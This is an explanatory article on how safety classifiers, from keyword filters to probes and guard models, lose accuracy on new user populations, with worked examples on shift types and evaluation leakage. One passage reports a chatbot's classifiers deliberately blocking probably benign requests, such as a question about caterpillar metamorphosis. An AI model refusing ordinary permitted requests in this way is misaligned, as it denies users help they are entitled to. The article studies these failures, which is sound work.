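# How safety classifiers perform on users unlike those they were trained on

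## What a safety classifier is, from keyword lists to guard models

A safety classifier is a program that labels text or images as harmful or harmless under a stated policy. Social platforms run classifiers on posts, comments and accounts, and chatbot companies run them on users' messages and the model's replies. Some classifiers are keyword lists written by hand, but developers build most of them by collecting examples, labelling each one, and training a program to reproduce the labels.

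A classifier's training population is the people whose text, as collected and labelled, it learned from. Eventually an operator applies the classifier to a new population, people who were absent or rare in training, such as speakers of another dialect or users in a country the product has just reached. A population shift is any difference between the two groups that changes the data the classifier receives or the correct labels. Whoever picks the classifier must then judge whether one with few trained parameters will perform better or worse on the new population than a deep network.

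Many decisions depend on safety classifiers. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, platforms must explain each moderation decision to the user, and the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* held 3.8 billion such explanations for a 180-day window in 2026. Platforms had made 43% of those decisions with no human involved (the count includes decisions about unsafe products as well as speech). At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, large language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests by June 2026, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Wallace (2026), *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*.

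### What a wrong flag and a miss cost

A wrong flag on a social platform can remove a post or cost the user their whole account. A high-school senior in Maryland lost her Instagram account over an accusation of child sexual exploitation, according to CBS News' *Some Maryland Instagram, Facebook users say Meta A.I. wrongly flags accounts*, and Meta told her that she could not request another review. A restaurant owner in Massachusetts lost hers on the same charge. She told Boston 25 News, in *'More than devastating'*, that she suspects a video praising her young staff, which she had captioned "love these kids". Meta has not confirmed what triggered the block, but her guess is reasonable. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms, which reversed 30% of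 them. The error rate over all decisions is presumably much lower, because people appeal when they think they have a case.

When a classifier misses a harmful message, the harm falls on someone other than the sender. The target of a threat reads it, and Yin and Zubiaga (2021) point out in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* that a hateful post has already done damage by the time moderators find and remove it. Wrong flags can also lead to misses later. An abuse investigator testified, according to CBS News, that Meta's automated reports swamp investigators with false claims and use up the time they need for real abusers.

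When a classifier guards a chatbot, a wrong flag does less harm but happens more often. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs classifiers on every request to its Claude Fable 5 model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that when a classifier flags a request, the system passes it to a less capable model. Anthropic chose to accept many wrong flags, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* describes a "safety margin" of probably benign requests that the classifiers block on purpose. In July 2026, users complained that the classifiers had blocked a question about how caterpillars become butterflies, as NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) reports. When a classifier misses a harmful request, the model gives help it should have withheld, and the person harmed may never have used the chatbot.

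### One message, six designs

Suppose the policy forbids threats of violence, and a user writes to a friend, "I'll kill you if you finish the series without me lol". The message is harmless. The scores below are invented to show the mechanism and do not rank the designs.

A keyword filter flags any message that contains a word on its list. If "kill" is listed, the filter flags "this heat will kill my tomatoes", but it passes a real threat that uses no listed words. Yin and Zubiaga conclude that keyword filters can deal with profanity but not with the nuance of hateful expression.

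Naive Bayes, the next step up, uses labelled data to set the weight of each word. It starts with the odds that any message is harmful and multiplies them by a ratio for each word, which is how often the word occurs in harmful messages divided by how often it occurs in harmless ones. Suppose 5% of training messages were harmful, giving odds of 1 to 19. If "kill" was 20 times as common in harmful messages as in harmless ones, "series" a fifth as common and "lol" a third as common, then a message containing those three words and otherwise neutral ones has odds of 1/19 × 20 × 1/5 × 1/3, or about 0.07, which is a probability of 7%. The method is called naive because it treats the words as independent of each other once the label is known.

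Logistic regression doesn't make that assumption and fits all the weights together. It adds the weights for the inputs found in a message to a starting value, then converts the total, z, into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The inputs are often n-grams, runs of n adjacent words or characters, so "kill you" can have its own weight. If the starting value is −3 and the weights are +1.5 for "kill", +2 for "kill you", −0.5 for "series" and −1 for "lol", a message containing all four has a z of −1 and a score of 0.27.

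A linear probe is also a weighted sum, but of a language model's activations, the long list of internal values the model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) as it processes the message. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) describes the simplest version, which averages the activations over all the tokens, multiplies each of the d averaged values by a trained weight, adds a constant, and converts the total to a probability as before. The language model is left unchanged. In Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights, d is 4,096, so the probe has 4,097 trained numbers. Because activations depend on context, "kill" beside "finish the series without me" can produce different values from "kill" in a real threat, and the probe might return 0.10 for the harmless message. If the chatbot has already computed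 the activations, the sum takes almost no extra computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes, some of them more elaborate than this one, now run in Google's Gemini.

Fine-tuning goes further by changing the pretrained weights themselves. *AfriGuard* (2026) trained AfroXLMR-base, a multilingual network adapted to African languages, for ten passes over labelled prompts to classify them as safe or unsafe. With so many adjustable weights, such a network can learn subtle context, but also the habits of its labellers. If they marked nearly every "I'll kill you" as a threat, the invented message might score 0.62.

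Guard models are language models fine-tuned to judge whether prompts or replies are harmful. The operator sends the model an instruction that contains the message to be judged. The template in *ExpGuard* (2026) lists thirteen unsafe categories, from violence to misinformation, then gives the conversation and requires the answer "safe" or "unsafe". Llama Guard 3, built on Llama 3.1 8B, covers 14 hazard categories, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, trained on more than 1.19 million samples, adds a label between the two, "controversial", according to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026). That label could suit a joke about murder. Like naive Bayes, the guard model in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measures how well each label explains the text and classifies by the difference, but it uses a network with eight billion weights instead of a table of word frequencies.

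In the last design, an operator asks a general language model whether a message is harmful, which requires no safety training data. Kramár and colleagues added each message to a fixed detection prompt and sent it to a Gemini model, which returned a verdict. A verdict alone provides no score to adjust, so Cunningham, Peng and colleagues measured the probability that the model assigned to the input being harmful.

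Operators often chain these designs. A classifier that uses little compute screens everything, and one that uses more handles the doubtful cases. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system in which about 10% of traffic reached the second stage.

### Two meanings of "simple"

| Design | Weights fitted to safety labels | What runs for each message | Invented result |
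|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | none; a person writes the list | a text search | flagged |
| Naive Bayes or logistic regression on n-grams | one per word or phrase, from dozens to hundreds of thousands | a short calculation | 0.07 or 0.27 |
| Linear probe | a few thousand | a language model with billions of weights, then a sum | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned network | usually all of them, often hundreds of millions | the same network | 0.62 |
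| Guard model | up to billions | the same model | "safe" |
| General model with a prompt | none | a language model with billions of weights | "safe" |

A classifier can be called "simple" because it has few trained parameters or because it doesn't rely on a large neural network. A keyword list is simple in both senses. A linear probe is simple only in the first, since its few thousand weights depend on a network with billions. An n-gram model with a weight for every phrase in its training data is simple only in the second, and it may have more fitted weights than the probe. A general model with a prompt has no weights fitted to the task, but it still relies on a large network. The term "simple rule" is best kept for classifiers that have few adjustable parameters and work directly on the visible text.

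The difference matters a lot for a new population. A classifier with few trained weights has less room to fit the quirks of its training population. In a classifier with little machinery, a word outside the list or the training data has no effect, whereas a probe can draw on whatever the underlying network learned from its pretraining text. If the new users' dialect was scarce in that text too, the probe has less to draw on. A finding about keyword lists is therefore weak evidence about probes, even though people call both simple.

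### Counting the errors

Every design that returns a score needs a threshold, the score above which a case is flagged. The logistic regression's 0.27 is a flag at a threshold of 0.2 and a pass at 0.5. Once the threshold is fixed, four counts describe the result. Here is an invented test on 10,000 messages:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Harmless | 196 | 9,604 | 9,800 |
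| Total | 356 | 9,644 | 10,000 |

Prevalence, the share of all cases that are harmful, is 200 in 10,000, or 2%. The miss rate, the share of harmful cases that the classifier did not flag, is 40 of 200, or 20%. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that it flagged, is 196 of 9,800, or 2%. Precision, the share of flagged cases that were harmful, is 160 of 356, or 45%. Accuracy is 97.6%, but it is close to useless here because a program that never flags anything would score 98%.

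Two common measures are meant to give a better single-number summary. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of harmful cases caught (80% here). It is twice their product divided by their sum, which is 0.58 in this test. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on harmful and harmless cases, which gives (80% + 98%)/2 = 89%. F1 is much lower because most of the flags were wrong. Those false flags barely reduce balanced accuracy because they are a small share of the many harmless messages. Precision and F1 also change with prevalence. If only 20 of the 10,000 messages were harmful and both error rates stayed the same, precision would drop to about 7%.

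Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in ten was a mistake. Even so, these mistakes amounted to less than one in 1,000 of all pieces of content. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives precision of about 91% and 92% for the two platforms at the end of the first half of 2026. These figures include human reviewers' decisions and don't measure misses. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), the company estimates precision by relabelling a sample of the content it acted on, which excludes any violating posts it missed.

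AUC doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half, so random guessing gives 0.5. (If the only scores were "flagged" and "not flagged", the table would give an AUC of 0.89, the same as balanced accuracy.) But it averages over thresholds nobody would use. An operator with millions of harmless messages cares about false-positive rates of 1% or 0.1%, so Cunningham, Peng and colleagues scored their probes on a version of AUC that covers only rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale.

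A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match the actual rates of harm, so that about 70% of the messages scoring around 0.7 are harmful. To calculate expected calibration error, evaluators sort cases into bins by score, take the gap in each bin between the average score and the actual share of harmful cases, and average the gaps, weighted by bin size. *Safety Reconstructed* reports 0.0875 for its own guard model and 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard. Because of the weighting, a large gap in a small group of messages may barely change the total. For example, only 45% of the 356 flagged messages in the table were harmful. If their average score had been 0.80, the gap would be 0.35, but they make up under 4% of the test and would add only about 0.01 to the total.

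### The assumption behind a test score

Developers get numbers like these by training on part of their labelled data and counting errors on the rest. Yin and Zubiaga note that this assumes training data, test data and future cases all come from the same distribution, so each message x and its correct label y are drawn at random from one distribution P. The test score is then an average over fresh draws from P, and the only uncertainty is sampling error. A miss rate of 20% measured on 200 harmful messages has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points, and testing on four times as many harmful messages would halve that error.

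Messages from a new population follow a different distribution, Q. The classifier's error rate can be higher or lower under Q than under P, and a larger test set from P can't show which. Even small differences in how people write can matter, as in the naive Bayes example. If people signal a joke with an emoji or a word from another language instead of "lol", the factor of one third no longer applies, and the estimated probability that the same joke is a threat rises from 7% to 17%. Among gamers, "kill" may be nearly as common in friendly messages as in threats, which would make the factor of 20 too high. The classifier is the same in both cases, and its test score still accurately describes its performance on the training population.

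Deep networks depend on the same assumption. Yin and Zubiaga review hate speech models that were among the best of their day on their own test sets but lost around 30 points of F1 (on a scale of 100) when researchers tested them on a different dataset.

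## Describing how the new users differ from the old

Unfamiliar vocabulary, a rarer harm or a different view of what counts as harmful can each make a classifier lose 30 points of F1 on new users. These causes need different fixes, so an operator who knows only the size of the drop doesn't know which fix to make.

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) describes two equivalent ways to split the joint distribution of messages x and correct labels y, and the main kinds of shift follow from them:

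p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

In the first version, p(x) is how often a message occurs and p(y|x) is the probability that it is harmful. In the second, p(y) is the prevalence and p(x|y) describes what harmful or harmless messages look like. q denotes the same quantities in the new population.

- Covariate shift: people send different messages, but the standard for judging them stays the same. q(x) ≠ p(x) and q(y|x) = p(y|x).
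- Prevalence shift, often called label shift: harm becomes rarer or more common but looks the same. q(y) ≠ p(y) and q(x|y) = p(x|y).
- Concept shift: people judge the same message differently, so q(y|x) ≠ p(y|x).

Two more kinds of difference matter in practice: sub-population shift and missing support. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses the term sub-population shift for cases where the training population is a mixture of groups, p(x, y) = Σ αₖ pₖ(x, y), and only the shares αₖ change. Missing support means that new users send messages of a kind that never occurred in training, so q(x) > 0 where p(x) = 0.

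Prevalence shift is easy to mistake for concept shift because it also changes p(y|x). *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a cough, which is more likely to mean pneumonia during an epidemic even though coughs sound the same. Likewise, an ambiguous "I'll kill you" is more likely to be a real threat on a forum where threats are common. But a prevalence shift multiplies the odds of harm by the same factor for every message, so a change in the odds for only some messages has another cause.

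| Kind of shift | Safety example | Symptom | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | a social-media classifier applied to chatbot prompts | more errors on message types that were scarce in training | train a program to tell old messages from new, then label a sample of the unfamiliar ones | reweighting, or new data if there is too little to reweight |
| Prevalence | a harm that is rarer among the new users | precision falls while the miss rate and false-positive rate hold | label a random sample | reweighting |
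| Concept | a slur that a community has reclaimed | confident errors on familiar words | have old and new judges label the same messages | relabelling |
| Group proportions | dialect speakers grow from 5% of users to half | overall error changes while error within each group holds | measure errors by group | reweighting, plus new data for a group with high error |
| Missing support | abuse of a group that nobody attacked in the training data | harmful messages with very low scores | count unseen words, languages and targets | new data |

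### Different messages under the same standard

People post opinions on social media but give chatbots questions and instructions, and a request for something vile can be polite. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) sampled prompts typed into a public demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, over two weeks in spring 2023. Four researchers labelled the prompts that an automatic filter hadn't cleared, and 7.1% of the final 10,166 were toxic. OpenAI's moderation service missed 88% of the toxic prompts in the test, and Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer, missed 97% at its recommended threshold.

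Lin and colleagues then trained separate copies of RoBERTa-base, a pretrained network, on each of six older datasets, on all six combined, and on half of ToxicChat. They tested every copy on the other half of ToxicChat. Training on ToxicChat gave an F1 of 72. The best of the older datasets, which consists of abuse aimed at conversational agents, gave 52, and the six combined gave 43. The network was the same each time, so the gap comes from the training data, and adding more of the older data didn't close it. Some of the gap is probably concept shift, since each dataset had its own labellers and guidelines.

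Training on new data is the most reliable remedy, but reweighting the old data is less work. To reweight, the developer retrains the classifier and counts each old message q(x)/p(x) times, where p(x) is how common that kind of message is among the old users and q(x) is how common it is among the new ones. If questions are three times as common among the new users, each question in the old data counts three times. This only helps if the old data contain enough questions to learn from.

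A lower threshold can also recover some of the loss, because Perspective's scores were more useful than its classifications at the usual cutoff of 0.7. In a trial sample, Lin and colleagues found that a cutoff of about 0.04 missed only 1 of 48 toxic prompts. They used it to clear 61% of their first batch without human review. An operator who did the same would still have to review the rest.

Developers have since built guard models for chatbot conversations, and they now commonly test them on ToxicChat. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) still uses it.

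To check for covariate shift, an operator can train a small program to tell old messages from new ones. An AUC near 0.5 means the program found no difference. A high AUC shows that the messages differ, but not that the safety classifier makes more mistakes on the new ones. New users who discuss football instead of tax returns are easy to tell apart and may cause no extra errors. Conversely, *DriftGuard* (2026) warns that a small increase in abuse aimed at an identity group can matter even if the overall mix of messages barely changes.

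### A rarer harm

Developers often create a prevalence shift themselves when they collect training data. Hate speech is rare in a random sample of posts, so they search for posts containing keywords associated with it. *NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024) did this for Nigerian Twitter. About a third of the tweets in its training sample were hateful, compared with 0.16% in its random sample of 30,000 Nigerian tweets.

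If only prevalence has changed, the developer can correct the scores by multiplying the odds by a constant. The constant depends on the new prevalence, which Lipton and colleagues show how to estimate without new labels. With two classes, their method reduces to the equation r = h·c + (1 − h)·f, where r is the share of messages flagged, h is the prevalence, c is the share of harmful messages caught and f is the false-positive rate. Solving for h gives (r − f)/(c − f). The invented classifier tested earlier catches 80% of harmful messages and flags 2% of harmless ones. If it flags 2.4% of the new users' messages, the estimated prevalence is 0.4/78, or about 0.5%.

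This estimate is unreliable when harm is rare. If the new users' harmless messages trigger the classifier 2.4% of the time instead of 2%, the same flag rate could come from a population with no harmful messages. Lipton and colleagues defend the assumption that p(x|y) stays fixed for cases where the label causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms. An intention to threaten similarly causes the words of a threat, but new users may well express that intention in different words.

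The Nigerian tweets badly violate the assumption. Only 7.5% of the hateful tweets in the keyword sample contained none of the search keywords, compared with 94% in the random sample. A classifier trained on the keyword sample would be trained on too high a proportion of hateful tweets, and those tweets would differ from most hateful tweets in the random sample. Rescaling its scores would correct only for the proportion.

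Even a valid correction can leave many cases undecided. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tested a system that sorts users' requests by intent and can decline to decide. When out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of the total, precision fell to 0.75. Exact reweighting restored it to 0.94, but the system then decided only 46% of cases. The test didn't use safety data, but a moderation system that sends doubtful cases to people faces the same trade-off.

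### Groups that grow and messages nobody sent before

Suppose a classifier misses 10% of harmful messages in standard English and 40% in a regional dialect. If dialect speakers send 5% of the harmful messages, the overall miss rate is 11.5%. If their share grows to half, the overall rate rises to 25%, although the classifier performs exactly as well for each group as before. An operator who knows the miss rate for each group can forecast this rise by weighting each rate by the group's new share of harmful messages. To make the classifier more accurate for dialect speakers, however, the developer has to give their messages more weight in training or collect more of them. The groups may also be hard to identify, because text datasets often mix dialects without labeling them.

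Reweighting the old data doesn't help if they contain no examples like the new data. In *What Did You Learn To Hate?*, Bourgeade, Chiril and colleagues (2023) trained networks to detect hatred of one target and tested them on hatred of another. RoBERTa-base, trained on racism and hatred of immigrants, had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for hateful and normal tweets) of 36 on a set of tweets labelled for misogyny. It scored 70 when trained on tweets from the misogyny dataset itself. About 45% of the tweets in that dataset are misogynous, so a program that called every tweet normal would also score about 36. The network trained on racism and hatred of immigrants therefore apparently flagged almost none of the misogyny. Training on a mixture of several misogyny datasets gave a score of 86, but some of those datasets share tweets, which may inflate the score.

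Misses caused by unfamiliar words or languages are hard to notice because the classifier gives the messages low scores and nobody reviews them. In one study that Yin and Zubiaga review, rare or unknown words appeared in 30% of the misses on Wikipedia comments and 43% of the misses on tweets. An operator can count the words and languages that appear in new messages but not in the training data, then read the messages that contain them. The count overstates the problem for linear probes and fine-tuned networks, which also draw on pretraining.

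Lipton and colleagues note that adapting to a new population is impossible in general if the two distributions don't share support. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) shows that the usual definition of a change in the standard also requires overlapping supports. The definition therefore doesn't apply to messages the old population never sent, because those messages had no earlier label that could change.

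### The same words, judged by different people

Some people use "queer" as an insult, and others use it to describe themselves. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* cites reclaimed words like this as an example of concept shift and notes that human annotators also struggle to judge them without knowing who is speaking. The label seems to change because the input contains the words but not the speaker, the listener or their relationship. If the input included that context, some concept shift would become covariate shift.

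*Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied messages that adults consider harmless and young people don't. Its 66 Chinese participants, aged 13 to 21, submitted toxic messages they had received, and the study kept those that three adult researchers considered harmless. Each participant also labelled 300 texts from public datasets that adults had judged harmless. This produced several thousand disputed messages (the paper gives both 5,092 and 3,588). The participants were more tolerant of language from family and friends than from strangers. Giving detection models information such as the sender's relationship to the reader improved accuracy overall, but it also led language models to exaggerate some risks.

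The study design could only find messages that young people judged more harshly than adults did. But earlier research that Li and colleagues cite found that teenagers often dismiss as "drama" what adults call bullying. A single stricter threshold for young users would therefore fix some errors and cause others.

The judges may also be following different written rules. In *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025), Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, tested guard models against its own detailed list of harms. Some models that were competitive on general benchmarks scored below 30% F1 on this test. Roblox wrote the test and was promoting its own model, but a drop that large is still a concern for anyone who adopts a classifier without comparing its training policy with their own. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional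 Verification*, treat this policy mismatch as a separate cause of failure from changing traffic.

#### The DIVE study

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison of classifiers with a varied group of raters. Its dataset, DIVE, contains 1,000 prompts and the images AI systems generated from them. The 637 raters, recruited in the United States and the United Kingdom, covered all 30 combinations of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. Each rater scored about 50 images on a five-point scale, once for harm to themselves and once for harm to others. The main analysis used 31,980 responses, or about 32 per image.

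A Black rater was more likely than a White rater to give the higher score for harm to self, with a probability of 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.55 for women compared with men and 0.503 for the youngest raters compared with the oldest. These differences are modest, and members of the same group often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.24 among all raters and 0.33 among young Black raters, the combination of age and ethnicity that agreed most.

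Even so, the choice of panel changed some verdicts. Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly compared a panel of five raters from one group with a panel of five from everyone else. Of the 450 images in the "bias" category, the Black, Latinx and South Asian panels each flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) that the other panel would have passed.

They then compared the raters' most common score for each image with the verdicts of two image-safety classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma, and of human raters trained in safety policy. All three had high miss rates on biased images and lower ones on sexually explicit images. LlavaGuard and the policy raters also had lower miss rates on violent images than on biased ones, but ShieldGemma did not. All three passed 307 of the 450 biased images (68%), 115 of the 300 explicit ones (38%) and 87 of the 250 violent ones (35%).

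The policy raters' results matter most because, if people trained in the policy passed the same images as the classifiers, adding more of their labels would teach a classifier to keep passing those images. But Rastogi and colleagues chose images on which earlier judges had disagreed, so the miss rates would probably be lower on ordinary images. They also didn't record the policy raters' backgrounds, so they couldn't separate the effect of policy training from that of life experience.

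#### Why relabelling is the only repair

If the new users send the same distribution of messages as the old, the ratio q(x)/p(x) equals 1 for every message and reweighting does nothing. In the intent-sorting tests of *Available Guardrails*, recalibrating with fresh labels restored precision to 0.91 after a mild concept shift, but only by roughly halving the share of cases the system decided. After a shift twice as severe, the recalibrated system decided no cases.

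A language model may be poor at predicting how the new users would rate content. Rastogi and colleagues tested a small Gemma model, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.02 with the human ratings. Telling the model which demographic group to represent raised the correlation to only about 0.23. Larger models may do better, but an operator would need human ratings to find out.

Researchers also have to decide whose judgement counts. Tonneau and colleagues gave strict written guidelines to four Nigerian annotators, one from each of the country's four largest ethnic groups. Three of them labelled each tweet, and all three agreed 90% of the time. The DIVE raters gave their own opinions on contested images and agreed far less. Guidelines make labels consistent partly by settling in advance the questions on which communities differ.

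#### Slang that changes with time

Slang can cause two kinds of shift: missing support, when a word is new and absent from the training data, and concept shift, when an old word takes on a new meaning. "Savage" was an insult long before it became praise, so a classifier trained on the older usage may flag the compliment. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* cites a 1933 book that lists nine ways word meanings change, as well as recent work on the faster changes that came with the internet. Some users also change their wording in response to the classifier.

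The symptom is an error rate that rises as the training data ages. A monitor that compares recent scores with earlier ones, like the one in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), can react to new words if they change the scores. It can't detect a new meaning if people use the same words as often as before. To detect new meanings, an operator can ask current users to relabel the same old messages every year. Because the messages stay the same, any consistent change in the labels must come from the people labeling them. Small changes take many labels to find. The monitoring in *Available Guardrails* detected a mild concept shift only 11% of the time within 2,000 checks.

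### An adult service opens to teenagers in Nigeria

Suppose an English-language discussion service trained its classifier on posts by American adults and now admits Nigerians aged 13 to 17. It draws a random sample of 30,000 messages from a pilot. Studies of Nigerian Twitter users and Chinese teenagers give a rough idea of what to expect, though neither group matches the new users.

The operator should first check for missing support, meaning kinds of posts that the new users write but the training data lacks, because this determines whether reweighting can work. Tonneau and colleagues found that 77% of Nigerian tweets were in English, 7% in Nigerian Pidgin, and about 1% each in Hausa, Yoruba and a mixture of English and Pidgin. Hateful tweets targeted groups including the Igbo, Fulani herdsmen, and northerners or southerners, who are probably rare as targets in American data, so the service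 needs new data.

Even the plain English messages will show covariate shift, with more about exams and less about mortgages. A program will easily distinguish the new messages from the old ones. The operator should label a sample of the new messages and retrain the classifier only if it makes more errors on them than on the old ones.

The proportions of different groups also change. Teenagers were almost absent from the old service but make up all of the new users. If the old service had a few 18-year-olds, the classifier's error rate on their posts gives a first estimate of its error rate on the new users' posts. The mix of users in the pilot will change too. If the first to join are mostly English speakers in cities, the share of Pidgin and Hausa will rise later.

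Measuring prevalence takes more labels than most operators expect. If harm is as rare as hate speech was on Nigerian Twitter, the 30,000 messages will contain about 48 harmful ones, and a measured miss rate of 20% will have a standard error of almost 6 percentage points. Bullying between classmates might be far more common than hate speech, so the operator should count each harm separately.

To test for concept shift, the operator gives the same messages to the original American labellers, to Nigerian adults and to Nigerian teenagers. The Americans need translations of anything in Pidgin or Hausa, or their confusion will look like a difference in standards. Suppose the Nigerian judges find 48 harmful messages and the classifier missed 36 of them. The misses might divide like this (the numbers are invented):

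| Missed messages | Count | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original labellers also call them harmless | 12 | concept shift | relabel under a revised policy |
| The original labellers call them harmful, and they contain words or targets absent from training | 15 | missing support | collect new data |
| The original labellers call them harmful, and the English is familiar | 9 | covariate shift or a badly placed threshold | adjust the threshold, then reweight |

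These counts are good enough to decide where to spend money first, but they don't prove what caused each miss. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) likewise says that no finite sample can exactly determine its measures of covariate, concept and label shift.

Tonneau and colleagues' results suggest how large the combined effect could be. They fine-tuned XLM-T, a network pretrained on tweets in many languages, on American hate speech data and measured its average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds. It scored 84 out of 100 on held-out American data and 0.6 on the random Nigerian sample. Much of that drop comes from the rarity of hate speech in the Nigerian sample, where a random ranking would score only about 0.16. But rarity can't explain all of it, because another network, DeBERTaV3, scored 30 on the same sample after fine-tuning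 on the researchers' own varied Nigerian data.

But training on Nigerian data alone wasn't enough. XLM-T scored only 3.3 after training on tweets about Fulani herdsmen and 1.9 after training on tweets from a protest movement and an election. The service would need examples that cover the range of harms its teenage users encounter, including many that no keyword search would find.

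## Testing on people the classifier has not seen

An operator will want to know how much worse the existing classifier is likely to do on people whose messages it wasn't trained on before paying for thousands of new labels. The developer's test score usually doesn't show this, because most developers hold out a random tenth or fifth of their labelled messages, which leaves the same people in both the training and test sets. If one message in five goes into the test set, an author who wrote 20 messages has a 99% chance of having some in each. The classifier can then raise its score by learning one person's favourite insult or hashtag, which won't help with anyone else.

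A developer can remove the overlap between training and test data by splitting the data by author, holding out a whole dataset for testing, or labeling a random sample from the new population. Only the random sample requires new labels.

### Splitting by author

An author split puts all of a person's messages in either the training set or the test set. This matters most when a few people wrote most of the harmful messages, as in the widely used Twitter hate speech dataset that Waseem and Hovy released in 2016. Klubička and Fernández (2018), in *Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction*, noticed the dataset's bias towards "a handful of overproductive authors". Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, recovered 14,949 of its tweets by 1,590 users and found that one account had written 96% of the racist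 tweets and another had written 44% of the sexist ones. Together the two accounts produced 65% of the hateful tweets. By their calculation, a rule that looked only at who wrote a tweet, flagging these two accounts and passing everyone else, would have an F1 of 87.

They then re-tested two deep networks whose developers had reported F1 scores of 93 and 94 on this dataset. Both original tests had leaks that had nothing to do with authors. Badjatiya and colleagues had learned their word representations from all the tweets, including the test tweets. Agrawal and Awekar had made three copies of each hateful tweet before splitting the data. If 15% of the data goes into the test, a hateful tweet there has a 98% chance of having a copy in training (1 − 0.15²). Arango and colleagues fixed the leaks first and separated the authors afterwards:

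| Macro F1 on Waseem and Hovy's tweets | Badjatiya and colleagues | Agrawal and Awekar |
|---|---|---|
| Original method, reproduced | 93.1 | 94.5 |
| Leak fixed, random split | 73.1 | 79.6 |
| Authors separated | 43.9 | 34.9 |

The last row isn't fully comparable with the others, because it uses two labels (hateful or not) and they use three. Recall is easier to compare. On a random split with the leak fixed, Badjatiya and colleagues' network caught 64% of the racist tweets and 48% of the sexist ones. On tweets by people it had not seen in training, it caught 15% of the hateful ones. Agrawal and Awekar's network fell from 81% and 77% to 3.5%. Judging from the published precision and recall, about half the tweets in the tests on new people were hateful, so a program that never flagged anything would have a macro F1 of about 32, only slightly below that of Agrawal and Awekar's network.

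The drop is much smaller when a few authors don't dominate the dataset. In *You Are What You Tweet*, Chaudhry and Lease (2020) tested a corrected version of Badjatiya and colleagues' method with both a random split and an author split, keeping the labels the same. On what remained of Waseem and Hovy's tweets, macro F1 fell from 80.3 to 61.1. Nearly all the racist tweets had disappeared from Twitter by then, so this was a test on sexism. On a dataset by Davidson and colleagues, macro F1 fell only from 69.9 to 68.8. The datasets also differ in their labels and labellers, so author concentration may not explain the whole contrast. A classifier with a small drop can still perform poorly. On Davidson and colleagues' tweets, F1 for the hate class was 34 with the random split and 31 with the author split.

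#### Spreading the data over more people

Arango and colleagues tried to correct the training data by allowing at most 250 tweets per user in each class and adding hateful tweets from Davidson and colleagues' dataset. They trained both networks on the new training set and tested them on a third dataset, from the SemEval competition. F1 for hateful tweets rose from about 21 for both networks to 53 and 62, although the new training set was half the size of the old one.

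Much of the improvement apparently came from flagging more tweets overall, including harmless ones. The networks flagged 4% and 6.5% of the harmless tweets before the repair, and 58% and 68% after it. In the SemEval data, 42% of tweets are hateful, so a program that flagged every tweet would have an F1 of 59.

It is better to collect data from many people in the first place. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) describes a dataset of tweets from 9,534 users, only seven of whom contributed more than two.

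#### When nobody recorded the authors

Many datasets contain no author identifiers. When Arango and colleagues asked the SemEval organisers which tweets shared an author, the organisers declined to say, citing privacy and arguing that detection should focus on language, not users.

Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023), in *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, propose a substitute that needs only the text and labels. They fine-tune a network on the task, extract its internal representation of each message, and group similar representations into clusters. They put whole clusters into the test set until it holds 10% of the data, with the same proportion of hateful messages as the training set. In the harder of their two versions, the test set starts with the cluster farthest from all the others and adds its nearest neighbours. On a Reddit dataset, four networks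 had F1 scores for hate of about 82 on a random split and mostly between 0 and 25 on this harder split. The method is designed to find a difficult split, so these scores are close to a worst case and don't predict how well a classifier will perform on a particular group of users.

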